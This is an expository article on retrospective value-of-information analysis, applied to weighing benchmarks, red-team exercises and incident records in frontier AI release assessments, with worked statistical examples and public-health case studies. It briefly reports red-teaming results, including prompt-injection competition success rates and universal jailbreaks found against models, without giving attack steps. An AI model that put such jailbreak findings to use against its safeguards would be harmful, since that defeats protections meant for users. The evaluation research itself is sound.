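# Retrospective Value-of-Information Analysis for Choosing Data Sources in Frontier AI Evaluation

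## Evaluation budgets, data sources and Bayesian decisions

Retrospective value-of-information analysis is a statistical method for working out, after a study ends, how much each data source contributed to the conclusion. The statisticians Jacob Parsons, Xiaoyue Niu and Le Bao developed it for public-health estimates, such as the prevalence of HIV, that combine several data sources. It extends value-of-information analysis, an older technique that helps people decide before a study which data are worth paying for. Both tasks also arise in AI safety, when someone must judge whether a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) is fit for release.

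The assessor may be the developer's own safety staff, an outside auditor or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. The assessor wants to estimate the target quantity θ, an unknown number that nobody can observe before release, such as the rate of serious harm once the public has the model. The assessor has a limited sum of money and perhaps a few weeks to gather evidence, and can spend them on more benchmark runs, more red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or do harm) or better records of incidents. A "source" here is a body of data that somebody collects, pays for and can remove from the analysis as one unit, such as one benchmark or one red-team exercise.

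Developers already mix these kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, reports benchmark scores, the results of internal and external attacks, and safeguards that OpenAI added after an incident. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's biological risks that same month, Anthropic called automated evaluations "necessary but not sufficient" and considered them alongside reports from expert and non-expert red-teamers.

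### The three kinds of source

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the answers. Each record covers one attempt at one task and contains the task, the model, the prompt, the settings, a transcript of what the model did, and a score. If the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a browser, the record also needs to identify the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. Developers, academic groups, auditors and journalists all run benchmarks, often the same ones on the same models, but most of what they learn is lost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Ghosh, Mai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the published result is usually a single accuracy figure, without the scaffold, prompt or random seed used to produce it. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis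 and colleagues, 2026), the figure can also be too high or too low. Models can be trained for any task precise enough to grade automatically, which inflates scores, while a capable agent may fail a task because it hit a rate limit or a CAPTCHA.

A red-team report records a search for failures. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024), a typical finding contains the prompt and the model's output, or a whole conversation; a category of harm; a risk level; and notes on how the tester arrived at that level. The testers may be domain experts, academic groups, specialist firms or members of the public competing for prizes, and increasingly they are other AI models. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian et al., 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found that human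 testers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals and that engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Success rates also depend on the unit counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a competition in which an attempt meant trying an attack and seeing the response, and a submission meant asking for a verdict on it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times, a success rate of about 3% per attempt or 13% per submission.

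An incident record is a report of harm or near-harm from an AI system in actual use. A good one gives the date, the system and its version, what happened, who was harmed and how badly, and how the reporter learned of it. Many lack some of these details. Reporters include users, journalists, regulators, developers' monitoring staff and people who compile public databases from news stories. Unlike the other two kinds of source, incident records come from ordinary use. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult test prompts do not represent average traffic, and Dziemian and colleagues likewise do not treat their success rates as real-world attack frequencies. A single incident can also strongly influence a developer's decisions. After what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, the company imposed strict new controls on its training and evaluations.

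### What they cost

Ghosh and colleagues, of the EvalEval Coalition research group, gathered benchmark prices in April 2026. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs agents under shared conditions, had spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across 9 models and 9 benchmarks. That averages less than $2 per attempt at a task, but costs varied widely. One pass through GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, cost from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model and the scaffold. An evaluation on PaperBench, where an agent must replicate twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, cost about $9,500, including $1,320 for grading by an AI judge.

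These prices cover only one run of each evaluation, which is weak evidence about an agent. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, success can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when agents must succeed consistently over eight runs. Running each combination of model and benchmark on the Princeton leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to roughly $320,000. Spending more also does not reliably improve performance. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. Evaluators can shrink older question-and-answer benchmarks a hundredfold and still rank models in nearly the same order, but Ghosh and colleagues put the achievable saving for agents at a factor of 2 to 3.5.

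Some tests are so elaborate that nobody repeats them. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 having an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. They put the cost of an Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler at about $20,000. Writing good test questions is also expensive. AISI valued a contract for chemistry and biology evaluations at £950,000, which covered questions, grading rubrics, expert baselines and expert grading.

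Expert red-teaming has no list price, because contracts tend to bundle it with other work. The clearest public figure comes from AISI's contract with Pattern Labs, which PublicTechnology reported as worth almost £460,000 for an initial six months from September 2024. That is about £77,000 a month if the sum covers only those six months. The contract pays for defences and datasets as well as attacks. Competitions look far cheaper. Dziemian and colleagues ran one with a prize pool of $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack, excluding the cost of the platform, judging and computing. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest on 22 models that offered $171,800. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across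 many requests. At $1.50 an hour, the rate that Ghosh and colleagues assume for a weaker chip, that would cost about $1 million.

Incident data are the hardest to price because an assessor pays for the reporting channels, staff and automated monitoring needed to notice and investigate incidents, not for a set number of incidents. OpenAI now applies automated monitoring to all tool-using traffic on GPT-6 Astra, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

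The UK government awarded a £5 million contract for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities (DSIT, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, 2025). The European Commission issued a €9 million tender, divided into six lots, for help with assessing systemic risks (MLex, *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission*, 2025). A $320,000 benchmark sweep is affordable within budgets of this size, but it leaves less money for other work.

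Evaluators can run out of time before they run out of money. Clarke (2026), writing for Faculty, a firm that does red teaming, says in *Beyond manual red teaming* that experts sometimes get as little as ten hours to test an entire domain of misuse. In a small trial at the firm, the median manual session produced five conversations. A few hours may still be enough to find a serious vulnerability. AISI found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert work, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the institute could not then properly test whether the final version blocked the jailbreak.

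### Choosing an action

To compare a benchmark sweep with a month of red-teaming, the assessor needs a common unit for measuring what each contributes, which Bayesian decision theory provides. The theory has four ingredients, all of which appear in a small example with invented numbers.

Suppose θ can take only two values, low and high, and that before any testing the assessor gives a 20% probability to "high". This is the prior: a probability for each possible value of the target quantity before the new data arrive. The loss function is a rule giving the cost of each action for each possible value of θ. Here it is in millions of dollars:

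| Action | θ is low | θ is high |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 |
| Delay | 10 | 10 |

The expected loss of an action is its average loss, weighted by the probabilities. Releasing now has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, and delaying has an expected loss of 10. The best action, called the Bayes action, has the smallest expected loss, so without further evidence the assessor should delay.

The assessor now considers a red-team exercise, which they believe would find a serious problem with probability 80% if θ is high and 10% if θ is low. Bayes' rule combines the prior with these two figures to give a posterior, the probabilities after the data. A serious finding raises the probability of "high" from 20% to 67%, and delay remains the best action. A clean result lowers it to about 5%. Release then has an expected loss of 5.3, compared with 10 for delay, so release becomes the best action.

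### What a source is worth before anyone has seen it

Because the exercise might change the action, it has a value, and the assessor can calculate that value before paying for it. The quantity is the expected value of sample information. Parsons and Bao (2018), in *The Value of Information in Retrospect*, trace methods of this kind to the middle of the twentieth century and to the work of Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961), who wanted to know whether an experiment was worth conducting and how large a sample it needed. In words, it is the expected loss of acting now minus the expected loss of acting after the data:

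$$\text{EVSI} = \min_a E[L(a,\theta)] \;-\; E_Y\Big[\min_a E[L(a,\theta)\mid Y]\Big]$$

Here *a* is an action, *L* is the loss function, and *Y* is the data the source would produce. Since *Y* is still unknown, the second term averages over all its possible values.

In the example, acting now costs $10 million. The exercise has a 24% chance of a serious finding, after which the assessor delays at a cost of $10 million, and a 76% chance of a clean result, after which the assessor releases at an expected cost of $5.3 million. The expected cost with the exercise is therefore $6.4 million. The exercise is worth the difference, 10 − 6.4 = $3.6 million, and the assessor should buy it at any price below that. If the assessor already has other data, the posterior from those data replaces the prior, and the same formula gives the value of one more source.

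For a Bayesian decision-maker whose model is right, this number is never negative. The assessor can always ignore the result and take the action that looked best beforehand. For every possible result, the action that minimises expected loss under the posterior does at least as well as that earlier action. Averaged over all results, the earlier action's expected loss is the same as it was at the start, so the second term of the formula cannot exceed the first. The two terms are equal if no result would change the best action. For example, an exercise with a 30% chance of a finding if θ is high and 20% if θ is low would leave delay as the best action whatever happened, so it would be worth nothing.

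The guarantee holds only on average. In the main example, there is a 4% chance that θ is high and the exercise still comes back clean, in which case the assessor releases the model and loses 100 instead of 10. More seriously, the guarantee may not hold if the assessor's model is wrong. Suppose the red-teamers catch only 20% of dangerous models, perhaps because they had ten hours rather than the several weeks the assessor had assumed. The assessor still trusts the 80% figure and releases after every clean result. The true expected loss is then 17.2, compared with 10 for delaying without a test, so an exercise the assessor values at $3.6 million actually raises the expected loss by $7.2 million.

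An assessor could not detect the mistake from the calculation made beforehand, but might detect it from the data by comparing the influence the model predicted for a source with the influence the source turned out to have. This is the reason for looking back as well as forward. An assessor who has finished one release decision and is drawing up the budget for another needs to know which sources moved the last assessment and which to buy for the next one.

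## Three measures of a source: expected influence, actual influence and surprise

To find out how much a source contributed, the assessor runs the analysis twice, once with all the data and once without that source. Each run ends in a Bayes action, which may be a choice, such as releasing the model, or an estimate of θ. If both runs give the same action, the source had no influence on it. Otherwise, the source's value is the amount by which the change of action reduced the loss.

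Let $Y_i$ be the data from source *i* and $Y_{-i}$ the data from all the other sources. Let $a_{-i}$ be the best action given $Y_{-i}$ alone, and $a_{\text{all}}$ the best action given everything. The saving is

$$V_i = L(a_{-i},\theta) - L(a_{\text{all}},\theta)$$

The assessor cannot calculate $V_i$, because it depends on θ. They can only estimate it, and the estimate depends on whether they have seen the source's data. The prospective value, or expected influence, is the estimate without those data. The retrospective value, or actual influence, is the estimate with them. The surprise ratio compares the two:

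$$P_i = E[V_i \mid Y_{-i}], \qquad R_i = E[V_i \mid Y_{-i}, Y_i], \qquad \text{ratio}_i = \frac{R_i}{P_i}$$

The prospective value is the expected value of sample information, as in the release example, calculated given all the other data. The retrospective value uses the source's actual result, so only θ remains uncertain, and the expected loss of both actions is calculated under the posterior from all the data. $R_i$ is never negative, because $a_{\text{all}}$ is by definition the best action under that posterior, but the true saving $V_i$ can be negative, because a source can lead the assessor to choose a worse action.

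In a retrospective analysis, $P_i$ takes account of every other source, including those that arrived later, even though it is called "prospective". It is therefore usually smaller than what the assessor would have calculated when planning the work.

### Where the retrospective measure came from

Parsons and Bao took the retrospective value from Peter Kempthorne, who proposed it in 1986 as a measure of how much a data point influences a linear regression. They added the comparison with the prospective value and the ratio of the two.

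The quantity is older than Kempthorne's paper. The statistician Morris DeGroot presented the same measure at a conference in Venice in June 1984. In *Changes in Utility as Information*, he calls it "observed information" and credits Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book, where it is called the conditional value of sample information. The measure uses the later posterior to assess both the old decision and the new one, so an observation never contains negative information. DeGroot contrasts this with a simpler definition, which measures how much better off the decision-maker expects to be after seeing the observation. Under that definition, observations that leave people less certain than before would contain negative information. DeGroot argues that they are still informative because they warn that the prior was probably concentrated in the wrong place.

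Confusingly, the same paper also defines "retrospective information", which is something else. It applies to data that arrive in sequence, and it values an earlier step from the standpoint of a later one. If the estimate moved from $\mu_i$ to $\mu_j$ and now stands at $\mu_k$, the retrospective information in that move, under squared error, is

$$(\mu_k-\mu_i)^2 - (\mu_k-\mu_j)^2$$

This score can be negative. Suppose one source moved the estimate from 0 to 3, and later data brought it back to 1. The move to 3 scores 1 − 4 = −3, because it took the estimate further from where it ended up. The retrospective value used here is computed by removing one source from the complete data set, so it doesn't depend on the order in which the sources arrived.

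The abbreviation PVSI is also easy to misread because its meaning changes between papers. In the 2018 paper it stands for "partial value of sample information" and means the unknown saving $V_i$, so the retrospective value appears there as an expectation of PVSI. The follow-up, *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* (Parsons, Niu and Bao, 2020), uses PVSI for the prospective value, which is already an expectation, and RVSI for the retrospective value. It also mistakenly calls PVSI "retrospective" in the sentence that introduces its formula.

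### Squared error

The measures are easiest to understand when the action is an estimate and the loss is the squared distance between the estimate and θ. The best estimate is then the posterior mean. Write $m_{\text{all}}$ for the posterior mean given all the data and $m_{-i}$ for the mean without source *i*. For any estimate *a*,

$$E[(a-\theta)^2 \mid Y] = \operatorname{Var}(\theta\mid Y) + (a-m_{\text{all}})^2$$

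The last term is zero for $a = m_{\text{all}}$. For $a = m_{-i}$ it is the squared distance between the two means. Subtracting one expected loss from the other leaves

$$R_i = (m_{\text{all}}-m_{-i})^2$$

So the retrospective value is simply the square of how far the source moved the estimate.

The prospective value is the average of this squared shift over the results the source might have given. On average the new mean equals the old one, so the expected squared shift is the variance of the new mean. The law of total variance says that the assessor's current variance for θ is the sum of two parts: the variance of the new mean, and the variance expected to remain after the data. Therefore

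$$P_i = \operatorname{Var}(\theta\mid Y_{-i}) - E[\operatorname{Var}(\theta\mid Y)\mid Y_{-i}]$$

which is the expected fall in variance. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, use this form to work out how much further surveys would sharpen estimates of HIV prevalence.

This example uses three sources and invented numbers. Let θ be the rate of serious harm on a natural-log scale, with 0 as the assessor's initial best guess. The prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. A benchmark, a red-team exercise and a set of incident records each give one reading of θ, with independent normal errors of known variance. The example ignores the hard question of how to turn such different records into readings of one quantity.

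In a normal model, each reading counts in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The precisions are 0.25 for the prior, 1 for the benchmark, 0.5 for the red team and 0.25 for the incidents, which sum to 2. The posterior variance is therefore 0.5, and the posterior mean is (1 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 3.0 + 0.25 × 0.5) / 2 = 1.3125. Converted back to a rate, this is about 3.7 times the initial guess.

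Without the red team, the precision is 1.5, the variance is 0.667 and the mean is 0.75. Adding the red team moves the mean by 0.5625, and the square of that shift, 0.316, is the retrospective value. Adding it also lowers the variance by 0.167, which is the prospective value. The same steps for the other sources give the rest of the table.

| Source | Reading | Error variance | Estimate without it | Prospective value | Retrospective value | Surprise ratio |
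|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1.0 | 1 | 1.625 | 0.500 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
| Red team | 3.0 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.167 | 0.316 | 1.90 |
| Incidents | 0.5 | 4 | 1.429 | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.19 |

The benchmark had the greatest expected influence, three times that of the red team, because it is the most precise source. But the red team had the greatest actual influence because its reading was far from what the other data suggested.

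The benchmark was not necessarily a poor choice, because under squared error retrospective value depends only on how far a source moved the estimate. If the red team had reported exactly 0.75, its retrospective value would have been zero, but the variance would still have fallen from 0.667 to 0.5. Cutting the sources that moved the estimate least would mean dropping them for agreeing with the others.

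The prospective values also sum to only 0.74, although all three sources together lower the variance by 3.5, from 4 to 0.5, because each value measures what a source adds when the others are already there. The benchmark would lower the variance by 3.2 if it came first, but lowers it by only 0.5 when it comes last. This matters when someone wants to drop more than one source. Dropping the benchmark and the red team together would raise the variance by 1.5, from 0.5 to 2.0, which is more than twice the sum of their separate values.

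### How large is a surprising ratio?

The retrospective value has no natural scale. Vidal and Castro (2010), in *Influential observations in the independent Student-t measurement error model*, note that Kempthorne's measures have no cutoff for calling an observation influential. The ratio is easier to interpret because it has a known average.

That average is 1. Before the assessor sees the source's data, their expectation of the retrospective value is the prospective value, by the law of total expectation:

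$$E[R_i \mid Y_{-i}] = E\big[E[V_i\mid Y_{-i},Y_i]\,\big|\,Y_{-i}\big] = E[V_i\mid Y_{-i}] = P_i$$

Once the other data are fixed, $P_i$ is a constant, and dividing both sides by it gives an average ratio of 1. This holds for any loss function, provided $P_i$ is not zero. In the earlier release example, a clean red-team result has a retrospective value of $4.7 million and a serious finding has none. The average of these values, weighted by their probabilities, is the $3.6 million that the exercise was worth in advance.

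The average is over the data sets that the source might have produced if the model were right, so the ratios in one assessment need not average 1. In the table above, they average 0.76.

If the shift in the estimate is normally distributed, as in the example, the ratio is the square of a standard normal variable. It exceeds 1 only 32% of the time and 3.84 only 5% of the time, and half of all ratios are below 0.46. A ratio at least as large as the red team's 1.90 would occur about 17% of the time even if nothing were wrong, although 1.90 looks high next to the other two.

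An assessor may want to estimate several quantities at once, such as the rates of harm in ten domains. With *p* quantities, suppose the shifts are normal and, on the scale that the loss function uses, independent and equally variable with variance *c*. The retrospective value is then *c* times a sum of *p* squared standard normal variables, and statisticians call the distribution of that sum chi-squared with *p* degrees of freedom. The prospective value is *cp*. Dividing one by the other gives

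$$p \times \text{ratio}_i \sim \chi^2_p$$

Parsons and Bao print this theorem with the ratio divided by *p*, when it should be multiplied by *p*, to follow the chi-squared distribution. A chi-squared variable with *p* degrees of freedom averages *p*, so the printed version would make the ratio average *p*², whereas the same paper proves that it averages 1. The appendix has *p* in the correct position but leaves in a variance factor, σ², that should have cancelled. The misplaced *p* makes no difference for a single quantity but is a serious error for ten. With ten quantities, the correct 5% cutoff is 1.83, and a ratio of 3 or more should occur less than once in a thousand times. Under the printed formula, a typical ratio would be around 100, so a reader would dismiss a 3 as remarkably small.

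Outside simple models the distribution has no neat formula, and the assessor has to simulate it.

### Leverage, Cook's distance and the four combinations

Statisticians have long used similar diagnostics in linear regression. The leverage of an observation, written *h*, measures how unusual its input values are, and hence how strongly it could pull the line, whatever its outcome. Cook's distance, introduced in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977), measures how far deleting the observation actually moves the fitted values.

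Parsons and Bao work out the correspondence for a regression with *n* observations, *p* coefficients and an uninformative prior. They treat each observation as a source and use squared error in the fitted values as the loss. The prospective value of observation *i* is

$$P_i = \frac{n-p-1}{n-p-3}\; s_{-i}^2\; \frac{h_i}{1-h_i}$$

where $s_{-i}^2$ is the error variance estimated from the other observations. It rises with leverage. The retrospective value is Cook's distance multiplied by a constant that is the same for every observation, so the two measures always give the same ranking. The ratio is

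$$\text{ratio}_i = \frac{n-p-3}{n-p-1}\; t_i^2$$

where $t_i$ is the externally Studentized residual: the gap between the observation and the line fitted to all the others, divided by the standard error of that gap. If the model is right, $t_i^2$ averages (*n* − *p* − 1)/(*n* − *p* − 3), so the ratio again averages 1.

The illustration uses a well-known data set on US employment from 1947 to 1962, with six other economic variables as predictors. Four of the sixteen years show the possible combinations of influence and surprise.

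| Year | Prospective value | Retrospective value | Surprise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 0.157 | 0.399 | 2.55 |
| 1962 | 0.258 | 0.304 | 1.18 |
| 1956 | 0.043 | 0.153 | 3.53 |
| 1954 | 0.142 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

Parsons and colleagues worry most about high influence combined with high surprise, as in 1951, because the conclusion then depends on data that disagree with everything else. Anyone with a few hours to check records should start with those data.

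The year 1962 had nearly as much influence, but the model predicted most of it. Such a source may simply be larger than the others, in which case Parsons and colleagues suggest splitting it and examining the parts. It may also differ from the rest in kind, which raises the question of whether the model should cover it. Many sensitivity analyses cannot distinguish a source like 1962 from one like 1951, because they delete each source in turn and report only what changes. For example, *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a Bayesian analysis that found no clear difference in baseline response between ethnic groups. The finding held when any one of four Asian data sources was removed, except for a publication that was the only aggregate source with data up to day 336. A source with unique coverage should have a large influence, but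 without a prospective value, readers cannot tell whether this one had more influence than its coverage would explain.

The ratio was highest in 1956, but that year had little leverage and moved the fit much less than 1951 did. Parsons and colleagues recommend checking such cases for copying errors and broken assumptions, even though the conclusion hardly depends on what the check finds. The highest ratio in any list calls for some caution. Under the regression model, each year has about a 6% chance of a ratio of at least 3.53, so about one such ratio would be expected in sixteen years.

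Low influence with low surprise, as in 1954, usually needs no follow-up. Parsons and colleagues make an exception if there is reason to suspect fabricated data, or if a large share of the sources have very small ratios, which may mean that the model overestimates the errors or misses a real connection between the sources. An assessor should check for the same problems when benchmarks agree far better than their stated errors would predict.

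### Influence is not accuracy

If someone recorded the red-team reading in the three-source example as 6.0 instead of 3.0, the posterior mean would rise from 1.31 to 2.06, and the estimated rate of harm would go from 3.7 to 7.9 times the initial guess. The typing error would also increase the red team's shift to 1.3125, which would raise the exercise's retrospective value more than fivefold, from 0.316 to 1.72.

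The posterior variance is still 0.5 because, in this model, it depends only on the stated precisions, not on the readings. An assessor who looked only at the estimate and its margin of error would notice nothing. The prospective value is also still 0.167, so the ratio rises to 10.3. A ratio that large would occur by chance about once in 800 times.

The retrospective value went up because it is calculated as if the model fitted to all the data, including the bad reading, were correct. Suppose the true θ is 1.0. Without the red team, the estimate of 0.75 has a squared error of 0.06. With the misrecorded reading, the squared error is 1.13. The true saving $V_i$ is therefore −1.07, while the retrospective value is +1.72.

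The same point follows more generally from another of Kempthorne's measures, which Vidal and Castro present alongside the retrospective value. The retrospective value is the extra expected loss from leaving out data that belong in the analysis. The companion measure is the extra expected loss from including data that do not belong, calculated with the posterior from the other sources. Under squared error the two are always equal. So 1.72 is the extra expected loss from discarding the red-team reading if it is sound, and also from keeping it if it is faulty. The number measures how much the choice matters but cannot be used to decide whether to keep the reading.

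This error showed up in the ratio, but others would not. For one estimated quantity in a normal model, a source exceeds the 5% cutoff only if it moves the estimate by more than 1.96 times the square root of its prospective value. This threshold is 0.80 for the red team and 1.39 for the benchmark. If the benchmark result had been mistakenly recorded as 4.3 instead of 1.0, the estimate would have risen to 2.96, much further than the red-team error took it, but the benchmark's ratio would have been 3.6, below the cutoff. The more an assessment relies on one source, the less other evidence there is to contradict that source, so larger errors in it can go unnoticed.

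### Which source is wrong?

A high ratio is a sign of conflict between one source and everything else in the model. In the normal example this is easy to see, because the ratio can be rewritten as

$$\text{ratio}_i = \frac{(y_i - m_{-i})^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\theta\mid Y_{-i}) + \sigma_i^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the source's reading and $\sigma_i^2$ its error variance. The numerator is the squared gap between the reading and the estimate from the rest. The denominator is the size of squared gap that the model leads one to expect. With the red team at 6.0, the gap is 5.25, and the ratio is 10.3 whether the red team is too high or the rest of the evidence is too low. If the true θ were 5, including the red team would have cut the squared error from 18.1 to 8.6, and every measure in the analysis would look exactly the same.

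DeGroot made a version of this point in 1984. After a single observation, nobody can tell whether an unusual value reflects a poor prior or a wrong model of how the data arise. Later work on detecting conflict has the same limit. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2013) describes a test that estimates θ twice, once from one part of the evidence and once from the rest, and calculates how compatible the two estimates are. Applied to the original red-team reading of 3.0, the test gives a p-value of 0.17, which is exactly the probability of a ratio of 1.90 or more. A low p-value could mean a fault in the data, the prior, the assumed distribution of the errors or the structure of the model.

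Finding the fault takes further work. In *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025) checked a model of the severity of the UK's third wave of pandemic H1N1 influenza and found signs that intensive-care data for people aged 15 and over disagreed with the rest. They list possible explanations including a real conflict with the other data, overconfident priors, and the way the model grouped patients by age. They propose relaxing one assumption at a time to see whether the conflict goes away.

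One faulty source can also make sound ones look surprising. When the red-team reading changes from 3.0 to 6.0, the benchmark's ratio rises from 0.20 to 2.26, although the benchmark itself hasn't changed. Parsons and colleagues had this problem with estimates of drug use in Ukraine, where two stable sources looked surprising until the analysts removed a third, whose definition may have changed between years. An assessor who finds several high ratios should remove the suspect sources one at a time and recalculate the others' ratios each time.

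Having many sources helps, as long as their errors are independent. In a simulation with thirty groups of data, Yang and colleagues shifted the true values of three groups, and those three showed the strongest evidence of conflict. With only three sources, a majority can be just two, and if those two share an error, the majority is wrong. In the example, the red team's original report resolves the disagreement, because it gives the figure as 3.0.

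## How the measures are computed, and what they found in public-health data

Every value in the three-source example came from a short formula, but most real evidence models don't have one. They contain dozens of unknowns besides the target quantity, and analysts fit them by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which produces thousands of random draws from the posterior instead of an equation for it.

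The retrospective value is still easy to compute, because it needs only the average of the θ draws from the fits with and without the source. With eight sources, this takes nine fits.

The prospective value is much harder to compute because it is an average over all the data that the source might have produced. The obvious approach is to simulate, say, 1,000 possible data sets for the source, refit the model to each and see how far the estimate moves, but this takes 1,000 full MCMC runs per source. *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information* (Strong, Oakley and colleagues, 2015) cites two health-economics studies in which a calculation of this kind would have taken 7.5 days and 37.5 days.

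### Replacing the refits with a regression

Strong and colleagues found a way to avoid the refits. They designed it for choices between medical treatments, and both Jackson and colleagues and Parsons and Bao adapted it to estimation. Under squared error, it has five steps:

1. Fit the model without source *i* and record the posterior mean of θ, $m_{-i}$.
2. Draw many values of θ, together with all the other unknowns, from that posterior.
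3. For each draw, simulate the data that the source would produce if the drawn values were true.
4. Regress the drawn values of θ on the simulated data.
5. Take the regression's fitted value for each simulated data set, subtract $m_{-i}$ and square the result. The average of these squares is the prospective value.

With *N* draws, and $\hat g$ for the fitted regression, the last step is

$$P_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(\hat g(Y_i^{(k)}) - m_{-i}\big)^2$$

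The method works because a regression estimates the average outcome among cases with the same inputs. Here the outcome is θ and the inputs are the source's data, so the fitted value estimates the average θ among the draws that could have produced those data. That average is the posterior mean, which a refit would also have given. A single draw of θ may be far from the posterior mean, but the differences average to zero for any model. One fit and one regression therefore replace the thousand refits.

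In the earlier red-team example, θ has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.667 without the red team's data. The red team's error variance is 2, so the simulated readings have a variance of 0.667 + 2 = 2.667. The regression of θ on these readings is a straight line with slope 0.667 / 2.667 = 0.25. The fitted values have a variance of 0.25² × 2.667 = 0.167, which matches the prospective value from the formula.

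At the actual reading of 3.0, the line gives 1.3125, the same as the estimate from all the data. This comparison is also a useful check in models without formulas, because the analyst already has the full estimate from the retrospective calculation and the regression should come close to reproducing it. The check is weaker for very surprising data, since few simulated data sets will resemble them.

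A source may contain hundreds of records, which is too many inputs for most regressions. Strong and colleagues advise replacing the records with a summary that estimates the relevant unknown. For a trial comparing two treatments on a yes-or-no outcome, they would use the sample odds ratio.

With other loss functions, the analyst looks for the rule with the smallest average loss over the draws. A rule turns data into actions, such as "release if the red team finds fewer than three serious problems". A very flexible rule can fit the noise in those draws and make the source look more valuable than it is, so Parsons and colleagues recommend trying several methods and comparing their losses on fresh draws.

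### Getting more from each draw

After the analyst removes one source, the others usually still constrain θ fairly well, so the missing source can explain only a small part of the remaining variation. In the example, the red-team reading explains 25% of the variance in the draws of θ, and the incident records explain 12.5%. In each case, the regression treats the rest of the variance as noise.

Parsons and colleagues reduce this noise in models with nuisance parameters, unknowns the analyst has to estimate but isn't interested in. In each draw, they replace the drawn value of θ with its expected value given the simulated data and the drawn nuisance parameters. For any given data, the new values vary less than the old ones but have the same average, so the regression still estimates the right quantity.

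Suppose half of the red team's error variance comes from chance and half from an unknown bias *b* in how the testers rate severity. An analyst who knew *b* would estimate θ as 0.45 + 0.4(*y* − *b*), where *y* is the reading. Regressing this estimate, instead of θ itself, on the readings gives the same line but cuts the noise variance from 0.5 to 0.1, so the same precision takes only about a fifth as many draws.

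The trick requires a formula for the expected value in each draw that is quick to compute. Many models have one, including those analysts can fit by Gibbs sampling, which draws each group of unknowns in turn from a known distribution. Parsons and colleagues have no equivalent for losses other than squared error.

### A bad regression gives a wrong value

Parsons and colleagues tried three regressions in their study of drug use in Ukraine to compute the prospective value of hospital records for estimating how common injecting drug use was in 2007. They used 15,000 draws. The generalized additive model in the table adds up smooth curves, one for each input.

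| Regression | Squared error on held-out draws | Prospective value | Time to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.067 | 0.61 | 46 minutes |
| Generalized additive model | 0.103 | 0.69 | 54 minutes |
| Linear | 0.309 | 0.47 | Under 1 minute |

These differences are large enough to change a conclusion. If the retrospective value were 0.6, the surprise ratio would be 1.28 with the linear regression and 0.87 with the additive model, so the choice of model would determine whether the source looked more or less influential than expected.

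Parsons and colleagues chose the neural network because it had the smallest error, but its estimate may also be inaccurate. Under squared error, the prospective value plus the remaining error should equal the variance of θ without the source, so the sum should be the same for all three regressions. It is 0.68 for the network, 0.79 for the additive model and 0.78 for the linear one. The comparison is rough because the analysts did not pick the held-out draws at random, but it suggests that the network's estimate of 0.61 may be too low.

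### Seventeen clinics in Swaziland

Parsons and Bao first tried the method on HIV surveillance in Swaziland, now Eswatini. Seventeen antenatal clinics in four regions tested pregnant women and reported results every two years from 2002 to 2010, and each clinic counted as one source. The model combined a level for each region, a shared trend over time and a deviation for each clinic. The target was the median prevalence in each region and year, 20 numbers in all, and the loss was the sum of their squared errors. Linear and additive regressions fitted badly, so they used a nearest-neighbour method, which averages over the most similar simulated data sets.

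Three clinics stood out for surprise. Dwaleni is in the table for contrast.

| Clinic | Region | Prospective value | Retrospective value | Surprise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAS | Manzini | 0.0012 | 0.0029 | 2.40 |
| Vuvulane | Lubombo | 0.0007 | 0.0016 | 2.31 |
| King Sobhuza II | Manzini | 0.0013 | 0.0023 | 1.69 |
| Dwaleni | Shiselweni | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.07 |

FLAS was the most influential clinic and the most surprising. Its retrospective value corresponds to a typical shift of 1.2 percentage points across the 20 estimates, compared with an expected 0.8.

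Vuvulane was almost as surprising, and its results from 2002 to 2006 differed visibly from those of its neighbours. But its retrospective value was only a little over half that of FLAS, because it had the lowest prospective value of all 17 clinics. One likely reason is that Lubombo had five clinics and the other regions had four, so the neighbours of each Lubombo clinic had more weight. All five Lubombo clinics had lower prospective values than every clinic elsewhere.

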